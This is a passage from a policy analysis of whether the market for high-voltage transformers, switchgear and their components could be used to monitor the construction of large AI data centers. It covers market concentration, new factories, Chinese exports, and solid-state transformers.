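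The Commission's inquiry also suggests that buyers can change suppliers easily. A very large majority of the customers who answered its questions about high-voltage switchgear and related products had already changed suppliers. Most said that transport made up less than 5 percent of the price, and a clear majority regarded the market for these products as worldwide. The replies about transformers did not settle whether that market was European or worldwide. Easy switching reassured the Commission, but it would be a concern for anyone monitoring data centers, because a builder could avoid the suppliers that report.

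Full order books limit that freedom. The IEA says that buyers who once compared several offers now often find only one supplier available and must negotiate years ahead. A builder in a hurry may therefore have far fewer options than the HHI indicates. An observer would benefit from this only if it knew which factory had the free slot, and in a given month that could be any of dozens.

### High-voltage switchgear

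The Commission counts equipment above 52 kV as high voltage. In an air-insulated substation, the breakers, switches and other devices stand far enough apart for the air between them to prevent short circuits. Gas-insulated switchgear encloses them in metal housings filled with pressurized sulfur hexafluoride and takes up much less space. Market shares for gas-insulated switchgear looked similar to those in the overall market, with Hitachi Energy at 10 to 20 percent and Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Pinggao at 5 to 10 percent each.

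The market for circuit breakers is more concentrated than the market for switchgear as a whole, though the Commission's figures are inconsistent about how much. Its table lists Siemens and GE at 10 to 20 percent each, while Hitachi told the Commission that both had more than 20 percent. Hitachi's statement fits better with the HHI of 2,000 to 2,500 that the Commission calculated, because the shares in the table would give at most about 1,900 if no unlisted firm had more than 5 percent. Three firms probably made well over half of the world's high-voltage breakers in 2018.

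Generator circuit breakers, a special type that protects the generators and transformers of power plants, had an even higher index, 4,000 to 4,500. ABB and GE each had 40 to 50 percent of the world market. A data center that draws its power from the grid doesn't need one of these breakers, but a builder that put up its own large power station might, and would then probably have to buy it from ABB or GE. This is the narrowest market in the Commission's decision that could involve data centers, but tracking its sales would reveal only some of the sites that generate their own electricity.

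When a site needs both transformers and breakers, an observer who misses the transformer order might still learn of the breaker order from switchgear records. But the two kinds of record are not independent, because Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova lead in both markets. The Commission also heard that buyers often invite bids for a whole project and expect a supplier to offer a full range. A builder who avoids those three companies for transformers will probably avoid them for breakers too.

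A breaker's destination is also harder to infer from its specifications than a transformer's. Manufacturers build breakers to international standards, and most of the Commission's respondents thought that products from different regions were generally interchangeable. A standard 345 kV breaker can go into almost any 345 kV substation, while a transformer with unusual voltages fits only certain sites. A distributor could hold the breaker in stock, or a utility could order it as a spare and use it elsewhere.

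Shares in these markets can also change quickly. ABB's share of world sales of modules for air-insulated substations fell from 80–90 percent in 2016 to 60–70 percent in 2018. These modules are a niche product, and a few contracts may explain the drop, but an observer relying on a list of companies would still have to update it regularly.

### Electrical steel and other inputs

If there are too many transformer makers to watch, it might be easier to watch the suppliers of their grain-oriented electrical steel. This steel comes from large mills run by companies such as Nippon Steel in Japan, POSCO in South Korea, Baowu in China and Cleveland-Cliffs in the United States. China makes about a third of the world's supply, according to the IEA. The steel accounts for more than 20 percent of a large transformer's cost, and its price doubled between 2021 and 2023. Some mills had switched to making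 a different steel for electric car motors just as demand from transformer makers rose.

The Commission's decision also covers three other inputs. A tap changer adjusts the number of winding turns in use, which keeps the output voltage steady as the load varies. Bushings carry the conductors through the transformer's tank wall and insulate them from the metal. Pressboard, paper and similar materials insulate the windings. The table gives world shares for 2018 and the HHI, calculated as before.

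| Input | Largest suppliers | Four largest together | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap changers | Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen 50–60%, Huaming 10–20%, Hitachi Energy 5–10% | 65–95% | 2,625–4,150 |
| Insulation | Weidmann 30–40%, Taizhou Xinyuan 10–20%, four others 5–10% each | 50–80% | 1,100–2,400 |
| Bushings | HSP and Trench 20–30%, Hitachi Energy 10–20%, GE Vernova 5–10% | 35–65% | 525–1,600 |

Tap changers come closest to a chokepoint. Maschinenfabrik Reinhausen, a German company, had more than half of the world market and 70 to 80 percent of the European one. Together with Huaming, a Chinese firm, it had 60 to 80 percent of the world market. An observer would have to monitor dozens of transformer makers to cover the same share of the transformer market.

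The maker of a tap changer sells it to a transformer factory, not to the owner of a substation. It knows what voltage and current the device must handle, and may know which transformer it is for, but it doesn't need to know where the transformer will go. The same is true of bushing makers. Insulation makers sell kits for particular windings, so their drawings may reveal something about the transformer's design, but not its site. Steel orders reveal the least, because a coil from the mill can become part of a 300 MVA unit or of many small distribution transformers.

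Input makers' sales records could still help inspectors check what transformer makers report. If a factory declares 40 large transformers in a year but has bought 60 large tap changers, an inspector would have reason to ask about the other 20, though the factory may have put them into stock or sold them as spares. The same records could also point inspectors to a factory that had never reported. Inspectors would then need the transformer makers' own books to identify the customers.

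A factory could get around such a check. Hitachi Energy makes its own tap changers and bushings, so it doesn't need to buy them from another company. A buyer could also order a transformer with only a simple tap changer, which crews adjust with the power off. Huaming is an alternative to the German supplier, and its records would be under Chinese control. These options make the check less reliable, but a builder would need the transformer factory's cooperation to use them.

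Transformer inputs may be more useful as leverage than as a source of information. A government that persuaded one or two suppliers to withhold tap changers could slow production at many factories at once. This would also hurt power companies and other users, as would a halt to transformer production itself.

### How many firms an observer would have to cover

The Commission's market shares allow a rough estimate of how many makers would have to report to cover 80 or 95 percent of world sales. The first row of the table shows the most favorable case the ranges permit, with the four leaders at the top of their ranges and every other firm at 5 percent. The other two rows put the six listed firms in the middle of their ranges, for a combined 50 percent, and divide the rest among the other 124 companies that can build transformers above 100 MVA.

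| Assumption about the smaller firms | Firms for 80% | Firms for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Each has 5 percent of the market | 8 | 11 |
| Each is about 5 percent smaller than the next larger one | 25 | 54 |
| All 124 are the same size | 81 | 118 |

The middle row is the most plausible, since companies in most industries differ widely in size, but its rate of decline is an assumption. About 25 companies for 80 percent and 50 or more for 95 percent is a reasonable working estimate. These figures are for companies, and an inspector would have more factories than that to visit.

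This estimate of how many firms an observer needs might be too high, because the Commission's shares cover power transformers of all sizes and fewer firms can make the units that data centers buy. But the shares also appear to measure the value of sales rather than the number of units, and the leaders probably sell more of the most expensive machines. If so, they have a smaller share of ordinary 100 to 300 MVA units, and an observer would need more firms to reach the same coverage. New factories also make the 2018 figures less reliable. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* forecasts that nearly 200 GVA (200,000 MVA) of new capacity will open in 2026 alone.

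If about 30 percent of capacity is in China, reports from every factory elsewhere would cover only 70 percent of the world total. But Christoffersen found that international trade met just 13 percent of world demand in 2023 and that most Chinese plants supply their own region. Without Chinese records, an observer could therefore learn a good deal about sites outside China but little about sites inside it. Collecting enough reports would have been easier in Europe in 2018, when three firms could have accounted for as much as 80 percent of sales.

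A builder would still have many transformers to choose from even if the observer could see most of the market. Christoffersen estimates world demand for power transformers above 10 MVA at 2,672 GVA in 2025. (He also puts the number of units at 2,588 thousand, but that must be a misprint, since the average unit would then be only about 1 MVA.) A gigawatt campus with five 300 MVA transformers needs 1.5 GVA, or less than 0.06 percent of a year's demand. If the observer could see 95 percent of the market, the remaining 5 percent would be about 134 GVA, enough for 89 such campuses a year.

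Some of that output would be the wrong size, and some of the small firms might be fully booked or unable to build for the voltage of the local line. But a hidden project needs only one factory that can take the order, and its builder can choose where to buy, so even with 95 percent coverage the chance of seeing it may be below 95 percent. The chance is high for a builder who isn't trying to avoid notice, such as a company that hasn't announced its plans.

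## The spread of manufacturing to more countries

Transformer makers have responded to the shortage by building and expanding factories. Demand for substation transformers grew by 116 percent between 2019 and 2025, and demand for generator step-up units by 274 percent, according to Wood Mackenzie data cited by pv magazine. Much of the new construction is in the United States, which has long imported most of its large units.

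The owner of a new factory matters as much for monitoring as its location. When a multinational opens a plant, an observer has another factory to cover but no new company to deal with. A local firm that starts making large power transformers is another company the observer must persuade to cooperate, and its home government may have no interest in helping.

### Makers in four countries

South Korea's two largest makers, HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung Heavy Industries, build transformers for lines of up to 765 kV, the highest voltage on the Korean and American grids. Both export heavily to the United States. HD Hyundai Electric's share of the American market for transformers of 100 MVA or more rose from 17.2 percent in 2024 to 25.7 percent in 2025, according to *HD Hyundai Electric hits 1,000-transformer milestone at US plant* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Cho Hyun-joon positions Hyosung Heavy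 Industries for US power boom* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hyosung has nearly half of the American market for 765 kV transformers. These market-share figures seem to come from the companies. A third Korean firm, LS Electric, is better known for switchgear and distribution equipment, but its sales of extra-high-voltage transformers more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

India also has locally owned companies that make transformers for the highest voltages. Bharat Heavy Electricals, which the government controls, and CG Power build transformers for the country's 765 kV grid, and both have supplied 1,200 kV units to an experimental station at Bina. Transformers and Rectifiers (India) also builds 765 kV transformers. These firms sell mainly in India but also export, traditionally to Africa, the Middle East and other parts of Asia. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova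 and Toshiba, which are already on the observer's list of companies, have Indian plants too.

The Turkish grid runs at up to 400 kV, and two local firms, Astor and Best, build transformers for it and export to Europe and the Middle East. GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy also manufacture in Turkey. A data center on a 400 kV line there could buy from a Turkish company or from a foreign company's Turkish plant, and the finished transformer would not cross a border in either case.

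Prolec GE began in 1995 as a joint venture between General Electric and the Mexican group Xignux. It makes transformers across most ratings and voltages, including units for Mexico's 400 kV grid. Its Mexican ownership ended in February 2026, when GE Vernova bought Xignux's half for $5.275 billion. The company has seven plants, five of them in the United States, according to T&D World's *GE Vernova Completes Acquisition of Prolec GE*. Prolec GE had bought an American maker, SPX Transformer Solutions, in 2021. One company now owns what had been three suppliers, though the deal may also increase competition. It ended a non-compete agreement that had limited GE's own transformer sales in the United States, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Energy Central's *GE Vernova Agrees to Pay $5.3 Billion for 50% Prolec Stake*.

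Other foreign investment in Mexico has little to do with large units. For instance, Hitachi Energy (2024) put $70 million into a factory in Reynosa, but that factory makes distribution transformers.

### New plants in the United States

American factories met only about 20 percent of US demand for large power transformers in 2024, when Siemens Energy announced its first transformer plant in the country. The table lists the main projects since then.

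| Company | Site | Transformers | Planned output | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi Energy | South Boston, Virginia | Large power transformers | Not disclosed | Production from second half of 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy | Gallman, Mississippi | 10–160 MVA, up to 230 kV | More than double its present Mississippi capacity | Production from 2029 |
| Siemens Energy | Charlotte, North Carolina | Large power transformers | 24 a year, later 57 | Production from early 2027 |
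| HD Hyundai Electric | Montgomery, Alabama | Up to 765 kV | About 50 percent above the present 105 a year | Completion in April 2027 |
| Hyosung | Memphis, Tennessee | Up to 765 kV | More than 50 percent above present capacity | Expansion by 2028 |
| Virginia Transformer | Colbert County, Alabama | 2–500 MVA | Not stated | Not stated |

All five companies were already making large power transformers, so the projects add factories for the ratings in the table but no new companies. Only Virginia Transformer is American. GE Vernova is also expanding the plants it acquired with Prolec GE. T&D World's *GE Vernova to Acquire Remaining 50% Stake of Prolec GE* (2025) reports a $140 million investment in Goldsboro, North Carolina, and *GE Vernova to spend $34.5M expanding Louisiana transformer manufacturing capacity* (Lutz, 2026) describes a smaller one.

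The extra output is large compared with what data centers need. HD Hyundai Electric's Alabama plant has built 1,000 transformers since 2011 with a combined capacity of about 200 GVA, so its average unit is about 200 MVA. Extending this one factory to raise its output of 105 units a year by 50 percent would add roughly 10.5 GVA a year, enough to equip seven one-gigawatt campuses at 1.5 GVA each. Siemens Energy's 57 units would add slightly more if they were the same average size.

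Companies differ in how much they disclose about such projects. HD Hyundai Electric publishes the number of units it can build. Hitachi Energy told Utility Dive that details of its capacity expansion in Virginia were commercially sensitive, though it had announced the factory's cost and number of jobs. Three companies also make competing claims about size without a common measure, so an observer can't rank their plants from these announcements. HD Hyundai Electric calls its Alabama site the largest power transformer plant in the country, Hitachi Energy (2026) says its Virginia plant will be the largest for large power transformers, and Hyosung expects to have the most capacity for "ultrahigh-voltage" units.

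Schedules are uncertain as well. Siemens Energy planned to produce its first Charlotte transformers in early 2026, but Stanly Journal's *Siemens to expand Charlotte facility for U.S. transformer production* (2025) gives the date as early 2027. Reports of the plant's cost also differ. pv magazine describes $421 million as Siemens Energy's commitment to a transformer factory in Charlotte, but according to City of Charlotte's *Siemens Energy Expands Operations in Charlotte, Creating More Jobs* (2026), that sum covers projects across North Carolina. The original transformer plant accounted for $150 million, and the company has since promised to enlarge it.

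Hitachi Energy's Virginia plant is scheduled to start production in the second half of 2028, according to *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory* (Behr, 2025). However, work began only in June 2026, and *Hitachi breaks ground on $457 million facility, 825 new jobs created* (WSLS, 2026) gives an expected construction time of around three years. Production may therefore be delayed until 2029, or it may begin in one part of the factory while builders finish the rest.

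As more production moves to the United States, customs records will cover a smaller share of the transformers installed there. An analyst with access to shipping records may notice a transformer imported from Ulsan or Monterrey, but one made in Alabama or Virginia for a US site doesn't pass through customs. The US government could require domestic factories to report their orders, so it may end up better informed than before, while foreign governments and private researchers will probably see less.

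### Chinese exports and orders inside China

US imports of Chinese "high-power" transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures reported by Bloomberg and cited in Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*. Digital Watch does not define "high-power". If it meant large power transformers, the United States would have bought thousands of them from China in ten months, when its largest domestic plant could build 105 a year.

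Prices make that reading implausible. In *How Transformer Shortages and System Dynamics Threaten America's AI Ambitions*, Powell puts China's transformer exports to all countries in 2025 at 64.6 billion yuan, or $9.29 billion. Even if the 8,000 units made up that entire sum, they would have cost an average of $1.16 million each. HD Hyundai Electric's Alabama subsidiary had revenue of about $400 million in 2025, or roughly $3.8 million for each of the 105 transformers it can build in a year. Chinese units are cheaper, but the United States was only one of China's many customers, so the actual average would have been below $1.16 million.

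Most of the 8,000 imported transformers must have been far smaller than 100 MVA. At that size they would total 800 GVA, about 30 percent of Christoffersen's estimate of world demand in 2025 for all units above 10 MVA. The term may come from a customs category, but even the top category for liquid-filled transformers in the international customs code starts at 10 MVA, and the next one down covers units from 0.65 to 10 MVA. The count therefore can't be used to estimate how many data center substations have Chinese transformers, and an analyst couldn't tell a 300 MVA unit from a 15 MVA one by customs code alone.

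Powell's figures are also relevant to the prediction by Harris and Harris that China would divert equipment to its own data centers. The value of China's transformer exports rose by nearly 36 percent in 2025, but the number of units grew by only about 2 percent, because the average price rose by about a third, to 205,000 yuan (about $29,000). The rise in value doesn't look like diversion, but the small rise in units might mean that domestic customers were taking the additional output. It might also mean that exports had shifted toward larger and more expensive models. Powell names no source for the figures, and an average price of $29,000 shows that most of the units counted were small transformers.

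Outsiders can at least see transformer exports, but an order placed inside China for a Chinese site does not have to involve a foreign company. Chinese makers such as TBEA and China XD equip a grid that runs at up to 1,000 kV, well above what any data center needs, and the country also produces its own electrical steel and tap changers. A foreign observer looking for signs of an undeclared Chinese data center would have to rely on the longer delivery times that Harris and Harris describe, but Powell says many Chinese factories already have full order books through 2027, partly because of data centers.

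Foreign-owned plants in China are a narrow exception. In August 2026, Hitachi Energy announced a $300 million investment in transformer and component production in Hefei, according to T&D World's *Hitachi Energy Selects Mississippi for $528M Transformer Factory*. Its managers in Switzerland might learn of some Chinese data centers through such plants, but a builder worried about this could choose a Chinese supplier.

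South Korea, India and Turkey have the same ability on a smaller scale, since local firms in each make transformers for the highest voltage on the national grid. A treaty body could still ask these governments to collect reports from their factories, but it would then depend on records from the state whose compliance it was checking. It would need another source, such as satellite images of substations, to verify those records.

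### What a new maker needs to reach 400 kV

A factory that makes medium-sized transformers can often build more powerful ones by using larger cores and thicker windings, as long as its cranes and ovens can handle the weight. Raising the voltage is harder because the insulation must withstand a stronger electric field without becoming so bulky that the transformer overheats or no longer fits on a railway car. A small gas bubble or speck of metal in the wrong place can cause partial discharges, tiny sparks that gradually destroy the surrounding insulation.

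The maker also has to prove that each unit will survive a lightning strike on the line. Engineers use an impulse generator, a tower of capacitors that they charge in parallel and then discharge in series so that the voltages add up. The pulse reaches its peak in about a millionth of a second. The peak is around 200 kV for a 34.5 kV winding, commonly 1,425 kV for a 400 kV winding, and about 2,000 kV for a 765 kV winding. A spark at these voltages can jump several meters through air, so the test hall has to be large enough to keep the transformer well away from the walls and ceiling. The hall also needs electrical shielding, because the instruments that detect partial discharges pick up radio signals and noise from nearby machines.

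This equipment is part of the cost of moving to higher voltages. HD Hyundai Electric is spending about $200 million on its second Alabama plant, which will be able to build and test 765 kV transformers (HD Hyundai Electric, 2026). The company broke ground in March 2026 and plans to finish 13 months later, in April 2027. It already had the land, a trained workforce and experience with 765 kV designs from Korea, none of which a new firm would have.

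Gaining design experience takes longer than building a factory. Calculations can predict the field inside a winding, but engineers also rely on records of how earlier units behaved in tests and in service. A newcomer can license designs, hire people from an established maker, or buy a working factory, as Hyosung did in Memphis in 2020. Several firms have entered the American market by buying factories. Buying an existing plant gives the buyer capacity quickly but doesn't increase world capacity.

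The last obstacle is convincing buyers. Besides auditing the factory, many want to see similar transformers that have already run for some time on another grid, which a firm that has never sold a 400 kV unit can't show them at that voltage. National utilities have often solved this problem for local makers by placing the first orders themselves, which helps explain why firms in India, Turkey and South Korea tend to reach the voltage of their own grid before they export at that level. A private data center builder with an urgent project might accept less proof than a utility would, but a failed transformer could leave billions of dollars' worth of chips without power.

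Siemens Energy and Hitachi Energy each planned to take two to three years from announcing a large transformer plant on an existing American site to starting production, and Siemens Energy's Charlotte plant is already a year behind schedule. Siemens Energy has made transformers for more than a century, including models above 1,000 MVA and 1,100 kV, so its schedule is close to the fastest a company can manage for a new production line. A firm that now builds at 132 or 230 kV would also have to design 400 kV transformers and get buyers to approve them. It could do some of this work during construction, so five to eight years is a plausible estimate of the time to its first regular sales at 400 kV. A company starting from nothing would probably need longer.

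### Where the list of makers is growing

Some data centers can use transformers rated below 400 kV. Hitachi Energy's Mississippi factory will make units rated up to 230 kV, which Walton (2026) describes as small and medium-sized in *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*. Kearney and Kaneko, in *Hitachi Energy va investir 528 millions de dollars dans une nouvelle usine*, report that the company intends them for data centers, semiconductor factories and other industrial users. The largest, at 160 MVA, could deliver 152 MW at a power factor of 0.95, enough for about 117,000 H100s. Seven of them and a spare could supply a gigawatt campus. A reporting rule would therefore have to state its threshold in MVA rather than rely on the makers' size labels.

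At 230 kV, a gigawatt campus would draw about 2,640 amperes per phase, 50% more than at 345 kV, and would probably need several lines to carry the current. But a builder willing to accept this could buy transformers from regional makers that have no experience at 345 kV or above. This part of the market is also the easiest for new firms to enter, since many of them already make smaller units at similar voltages.

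Some AI data centers now connect at the highest voltages on the American grid. Evertiq's *Hyosung secures $287 million US orders for UHV transformers* (2026) reports that Hyosung won orders worth $163 million for 765 kV transformers and $124 million for 345 kV units, all for new AI data centers in the north and south of the country. (The company calls both "ultra-high-voltage", a term engineers usually keep for lines above 800 kV.) Hyosung says its Memphis plant is the only American factory able to make 765 kV transformers (Lim, 2026, *Hyosung scales up US factories for AI power boom*). HD Hyundai Electric plans to become the second domestic producer in 2027, although buyers can already import them from South Korea and elsewhere. Monitoring sites on 765 kV lines would mean tracking far fewer companies than monitoring sites at 230 kV, but a builder who wanted to avoid attention could choose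 a lower voltage.

Between these extremes, at 345 to 500 kV, established firms are doing most of the expanding. Plant Services' *Virginia Transformer to build new Alabama transformer plant, hire 1,100* describes a factory for units of up to 500 MVA, which the company will model on its existing 500 kV plant in Georgia. Any thorough list of makers in this range would already have included Virginia Transformer. Regional firms elsewhere may well be moving up to these voltages, but that takes five to eight years, so few of those reacting to the present shortage will reach the market before 2030.

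The number of companies making transformers in the ratings that large data centers use is thus growing slowly, if at all. Mergers are reducing it in places, and are also reducing the number of independent component makers. MarineLink's *Trench Group to Be Acquired by GE Vernova* reports that GE Vernova has agreed to buy Trench, a leading supplier of bushings, for $9 billion and expects to complete the deal in late 2027. After that, an inspector checking GE Vernova's transformer reports against its bushing purchases would partly be comparing the company's own records with each other.

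Factory capacity is growing much faster than the number of firms, and the added capacity alone will make avoidance easier. If the American plants open on schedule and demand doesn't absorb all their output, a builder in a hurry who has little choice of maker in 2026 could have several offers by 2029.

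## Suppliers of the equipment inside the data center

A data center builder has a wide choice of suppliers for the equipment beyond the main substation. A gigawatt campus needs hundreds of medium-voltage switchboards and distribution transformers, and most of them are standard products that factories, hospitals and office towers also use. An observer who missed the order for the large transformers might still hope to notice these purchases because there are so many of them.

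### What a 100 MW building needs

Equipment makers publish reference designs to show customers how their products fit together in a complete data center. Schneider Electric's *Reference Design 101* (2016) covers a site with an IT load (the power that servers and network equipment draw) of 56 MW and a maximum demand, including cooling, of 80 MVA. Three 40 MVA transformers step the power down from a utility line at 90 to 140 kV. Two can carry the full load, so the third is a spare. Three main switchboards send the power to two buildings, where three more switchboards per building feed a total of 36 server rooms. Each room has a 2.5 MVA distribution transformer and a small switchboard that selects between two incoming cables.

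The table scales this equipment up to 100 MW of IT load, again with one spare among the transformers at the gate.

| Equipment | 56 MW design | Scaled to 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage step-down transformers (40 MVA) | 3 | 5 |
| Main and building switchboards, medium voltage | 9 | 16 |
| Server room switchboards, medium voltage | 36 | 64 |
| Distribution transformers (2.5 MVA) | 36 | 64 |

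Although the design is ten years old, the scaled-up version would draw 135 MW at a power factor of 0.95. This is close to the 136 MW that Siemens (2026) gives for a new design for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks with 100 MW of IT load.

Larger distribution transformers would reduce the count. In *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024) describe a Microsoft building that they believe has 48 MW of IT load. They counted four transformers for each of its five halls in an aerial image, or about 42 per 100 MW, and estimated that each was rated at 3 MVA. A 100 MW building therefore probably has 40 to 65 distribution transformers and only three to five high-voltage units at its grid connection.

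Those few high-voltage units may also be too small to meet the usual definition of a large power transformer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the typical rating at 50 to 100 MVA, and their example 150 MW campus has two 80 MVA units, or three with a spare. A register of transformers rated 100 MVA or more would miss both this campus and Schneider Electric's design, even though neither builder was trying to avoid it.

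### Between the factory and the site

Schneider Electric (France), Eaton (Ireland, run largely from the United States), ABB (Switzerland) and Siemens (Germany) sell medium-voltage switchgear around the world. ABB kept its medium-voltage business when it sold its high-voltage business to Hitachi, and Siemens did the same when it spun off Siemens Energy. Vertiv, an American company best known for backup power and cooling, also sells switchgear and complete power modules. Powell Industries, a Houston manufacturer, builds custom switchgear for oil and gas plants, utilities and, increasingly, data centers. These companies compete with many regional makers, such as Ormazabal in Spain, LS Electric in South Korea and Chint in China.

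*Inside the 800VDC Revolution* (Bontigui, Eliahou Ontiveros and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a commercial model that covers more than 500 suppliers of over 70 types of data center equipment, which gives an idea of how many companies an observer would have to follow. Not all of them make switchgear or transformers, but the number is several times Christoffersen's count of companies that can build transformers above 100 MVA.

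Much of the equipment also passes through other companies before it reaches a data center. Distributors buy transformers and switchgear in bulk and sell them from stock. Panel builders buy breakers, relays and meters from firms such as ABB, mount them in cabinets and sell the finished switchboards under their own names. Module makers install switchgear, transformers and backup batteries in a steel enclosure or on a frame, so site crews only have to set it down and connect the cables. Some large manufacturers do this themselves. Siemens sells factory-tested medium- and low-voltage modules, and Schneider Electric's design puts the main switchboards in prefabricated substations.

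Each company in the chain may know only its own customer. A breaker manufacturer knows which panel builder bought the breaker, and the panel builder may know only that the switchboard went to a module maker. The module maker knows more because it assembles whole power rooms with enough battery backup for a hall of servers. Module makers are therefore probably the most useful suppliers at this level for an observer to question. But a builder can avoid module makers by buying the parts separately and hiring electricians to assemble them on site.

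### Why ordinary orders reveal little

The specification for a large power transformer describes a particular grid connection, while the one for a distribution transformer usually describes a common product. Data center designers deliberately choose common sizes. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, operators divide their halls into pods, groups of servers with their own electrical equipment, and size each pod around the cheapest and most readily available units. The 3 MVA transformers at the Microsoft site are a size that many industries buy. Nothing about such a transformer ties it to computing, and if a distributor sells it from stock, the factory finished it before anyone had chosen a site.

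A builder can also divide the purchases among suppliers. Schneider Electric's design allows construction in six stages of 9.36 MW, each with six distribution transformers. If the builder used a different supplier for every stage, no supplier would receive an order for more than six transformers, and an order of that size could equally be for a hospital or a medium-sized factory.

Trade statistics are too coarse to fill the gap. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, a paper by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for American manufacturing, puts US switchgear imports at $21.7 billion in 2025. Mexico supplied 40 percent, Canada 9 percent, and Germany and China 6 percent each. However, the customs heading behind these figures covers control and distribution panels of all voltages, including the cabinets that control factory machinery.

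The group also suspects that Chinese companies send transformers to the United States through Vietnam. China's exports to Vietnam under the transformer heading rose by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, about as much as Vietnam's exports to the United States did. That heading also includes chargers and computer power supplies, so the match may have little to do with grid equipment. But if the group is right, an import record could name the wrong country of manufacture as well as omit the final user.

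### Orders that could still stand out

A campus with a gigawatt of IT load would need about 640 identical distribution transformers at the ratio in Schneider Electric's design. Few other projects need so many at one site. A joint design by Eaton and the cooling company Trane repeats a 102.4 MW block eight times. Each block has about ten very large chillers and 20 pumps with motors of up to 1,500 horsepower, which run at 4,160 V and need their own medium-voltage controls. A builder who followed this design would order roughly 80 chillers and 160 pumps, which the manufacturers would certainly notice.

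Large orders can also mislead, because a company that builds many data centers may buy hundreds of transformers at once, store them and distribute them among its sites. The manufacturer would then know that the customer was expanding but might not know where. Even this would be useful to know if the company had announced nothing. A builder who wanted secrecy would have reason to order fewer transformers at a time.

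A transformer's output voltage could narrow the search a little. Most large buildings in the United States use 480 or 208 V, but many data centers there distribute power at 415 V. A batch of 3 MVA transformers with a 415 V output, bound for an American site, would suggest a data center. The clue would not work in Europe, where nearly all buildings use about 400 V, and an American builder could choose 480 V instead.

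Backup generators are a better clue, because a steelworks as large as a data center buys plenty of transformers but doesn't normally back up its whole load. In Schneider Electric's design, each distribution transformer has a diesel generator of the same rating, so a 100 MW building would have about 64 of each. An observer would need to combine records from unrelated suppliers to see this pattern, and the pattern may become less common. Bontigui and colleagues think Meta will probably leave generators out of new sites, and they report that Microsoft's new designs have them for only part of the load.

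### Direct current at 800 volts

Data centers are also changing how they carry power to the racks. Most now distribute alternating current at 415 or 480 V and convert it inside the rack to direct current at about 50 V. A 600 kW rack needs 12,500 amperes at 48 V but only 750 at 800 V. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that at 48 V, the power conversion equipment for a 600 kW rack would fill an entire rack, leaving no room for servers, and a 1 MW rack would need about 200 kg of copper bars.

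They expect the change to 800 V to come in four phases.

| Expected period | Where alternating current becomes 800 V direct current | Equipment that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | A power rack near the servers | Almost none |
| 2027–28 | A power rack, now for servers that accept only 800 V | Central backup batteries at some sites |
| Late 2028–29 | A central rectifier outside the server hall | Low-voltage switchgear that divides power among the racks |
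| After 2029 | A solid-state transformer | Distribution transformers and the central rectifier |

Distribution transformers thus remain in the first three phases. Microchip's *How SSTs are Reshaping Data Center Infrastructure* describes early 800-volt sites with two conventional transformer stages, one from 34.5 kV to 13.8 kV and one from 13.8 kV to 480 V. Medium-voltage switchgear remains in every phase because the utility still supplies alternating current.

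### Solid-state transformers

A solid-state transformer combines the functions of a distribution transformer and a rectifier. Semiconductor switches first convert medium-voltage alternating current to direct current. Other switches convert it back to alternating current at 20,000 cycles per second or more and pass it through a small transformer, which lowers the voltage and keeps the server side electrically separate from the grid. A final stage converts the output to 800 V direct current.

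The high frequency makes the small transformer possible. For a sinusoidal voltage, the relation is

V = 4.44 × f × N × A × B

where f is the frequency, N the number of turns in the winding, A the cross-section of the core and B the peak strength of the magnetic field in it. Raising f from 60 to 20,000 would allow a cross-section 333 times smaller if nothing else changed. In practice, core materials suited to high frequencies can't carry such strong fields, and Bontigui and colleagues put the reduction in core size at roughly 90 percent. The new core contains almost no grain-oriented steel, so the records of steel mills would be no help in tracking these units.

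The technology was still at the pilot stage in 2026. No maker had completed US safety certification for data center use by May, and Bontigui and colleagues don't expect large-scale adoption before early 2029. The San Diego Supercomputer Center announced in August that it would install two units to supply 2 MW from a 12 kV campus network. The center expects to be among the first working AI data centers in the United States to demonstrate the equipment (SDSC, 2026). The solar inverter maker Enphase has developed a 1.25 MW unit and plans to sell it from 2028, according to TaiyangNews' *Enphase Develops AI Data Center SST*. China may be slightly ahead, since Chinese trade publications report that China XD has already deployed 2.4 MW units in data centers.

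Conventional distribution transformers may remain in use longer than this timetable implies. Researchers at ETH Zurich built a 400 kW solid-state prototype with an efficiency of 98 percent, but they also found that an ordinary transformer combined with a modern rectifier could match such a device. Ordinary transformers also have a long record of reliability and typically last 30 to 40 years.

### Does the new equipment remove the large transformer?

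Solid-state transformers that convert medium voltage directly to 800 V remove the need for a conventional distribution transformer, but not for the high-voltage unit at the gate. Some descriptions nonetheless suggest that data centers will soon need no conventional transformers. Golden, in *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem*, writes that the direct conversion means "bypassing the conventional transformer entirely" and avoiding the queues for grid connections.

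A data center on a 138, 230 or 345 kV line would still need a step-down transformer in front of any of these units, because they accept much lower voltages. Enphase's unit accepts up to 35 kV. Siemens and Reinhausen, the leading maker of tap changers, plan one for networks of up to 36 kV, according to Bayern Innovativ's *New Transformer for Data Centers*. Bontigui and colleagues put the top of the range at 45 kV. Even Wolfspeed, which sells the semiconductors, assumes in *Answering the Call* (2026) that AI data centers receive power at about 13.8 to 35 kV.

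Some prototypes are much further from replacing large equipment. Electronic Design's *Novel Solid-State Transformer Supports 800-V DC Power in AI Data Centers* presents a 250 kW device as a way of "eliminating bulky low-frequency transformers", but the device takes an input of only 3.3 kV. A building with 100 MW of IT load would need 400 of these devices, plus conventional transformers to bring even a 13.8 kV supply down to 3.3 kV.

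A solid-state unit for transmission voltage is physically possible. At 345 kV, the peak voltage between a conductor and the ground is 282 kV, ten times as high as at 34.5 kV, so the unit would need about ten times as many switches in series. Its insulation would also have to survive lightning on the transmission line. The converter stations of long-distance direct-current lines already connect hundreds or thousands of switching modules in series. Golden lists Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Electric as the companies that build these stations, so a data center that used such a unit would probably still buy from a leading high-voltage maker.

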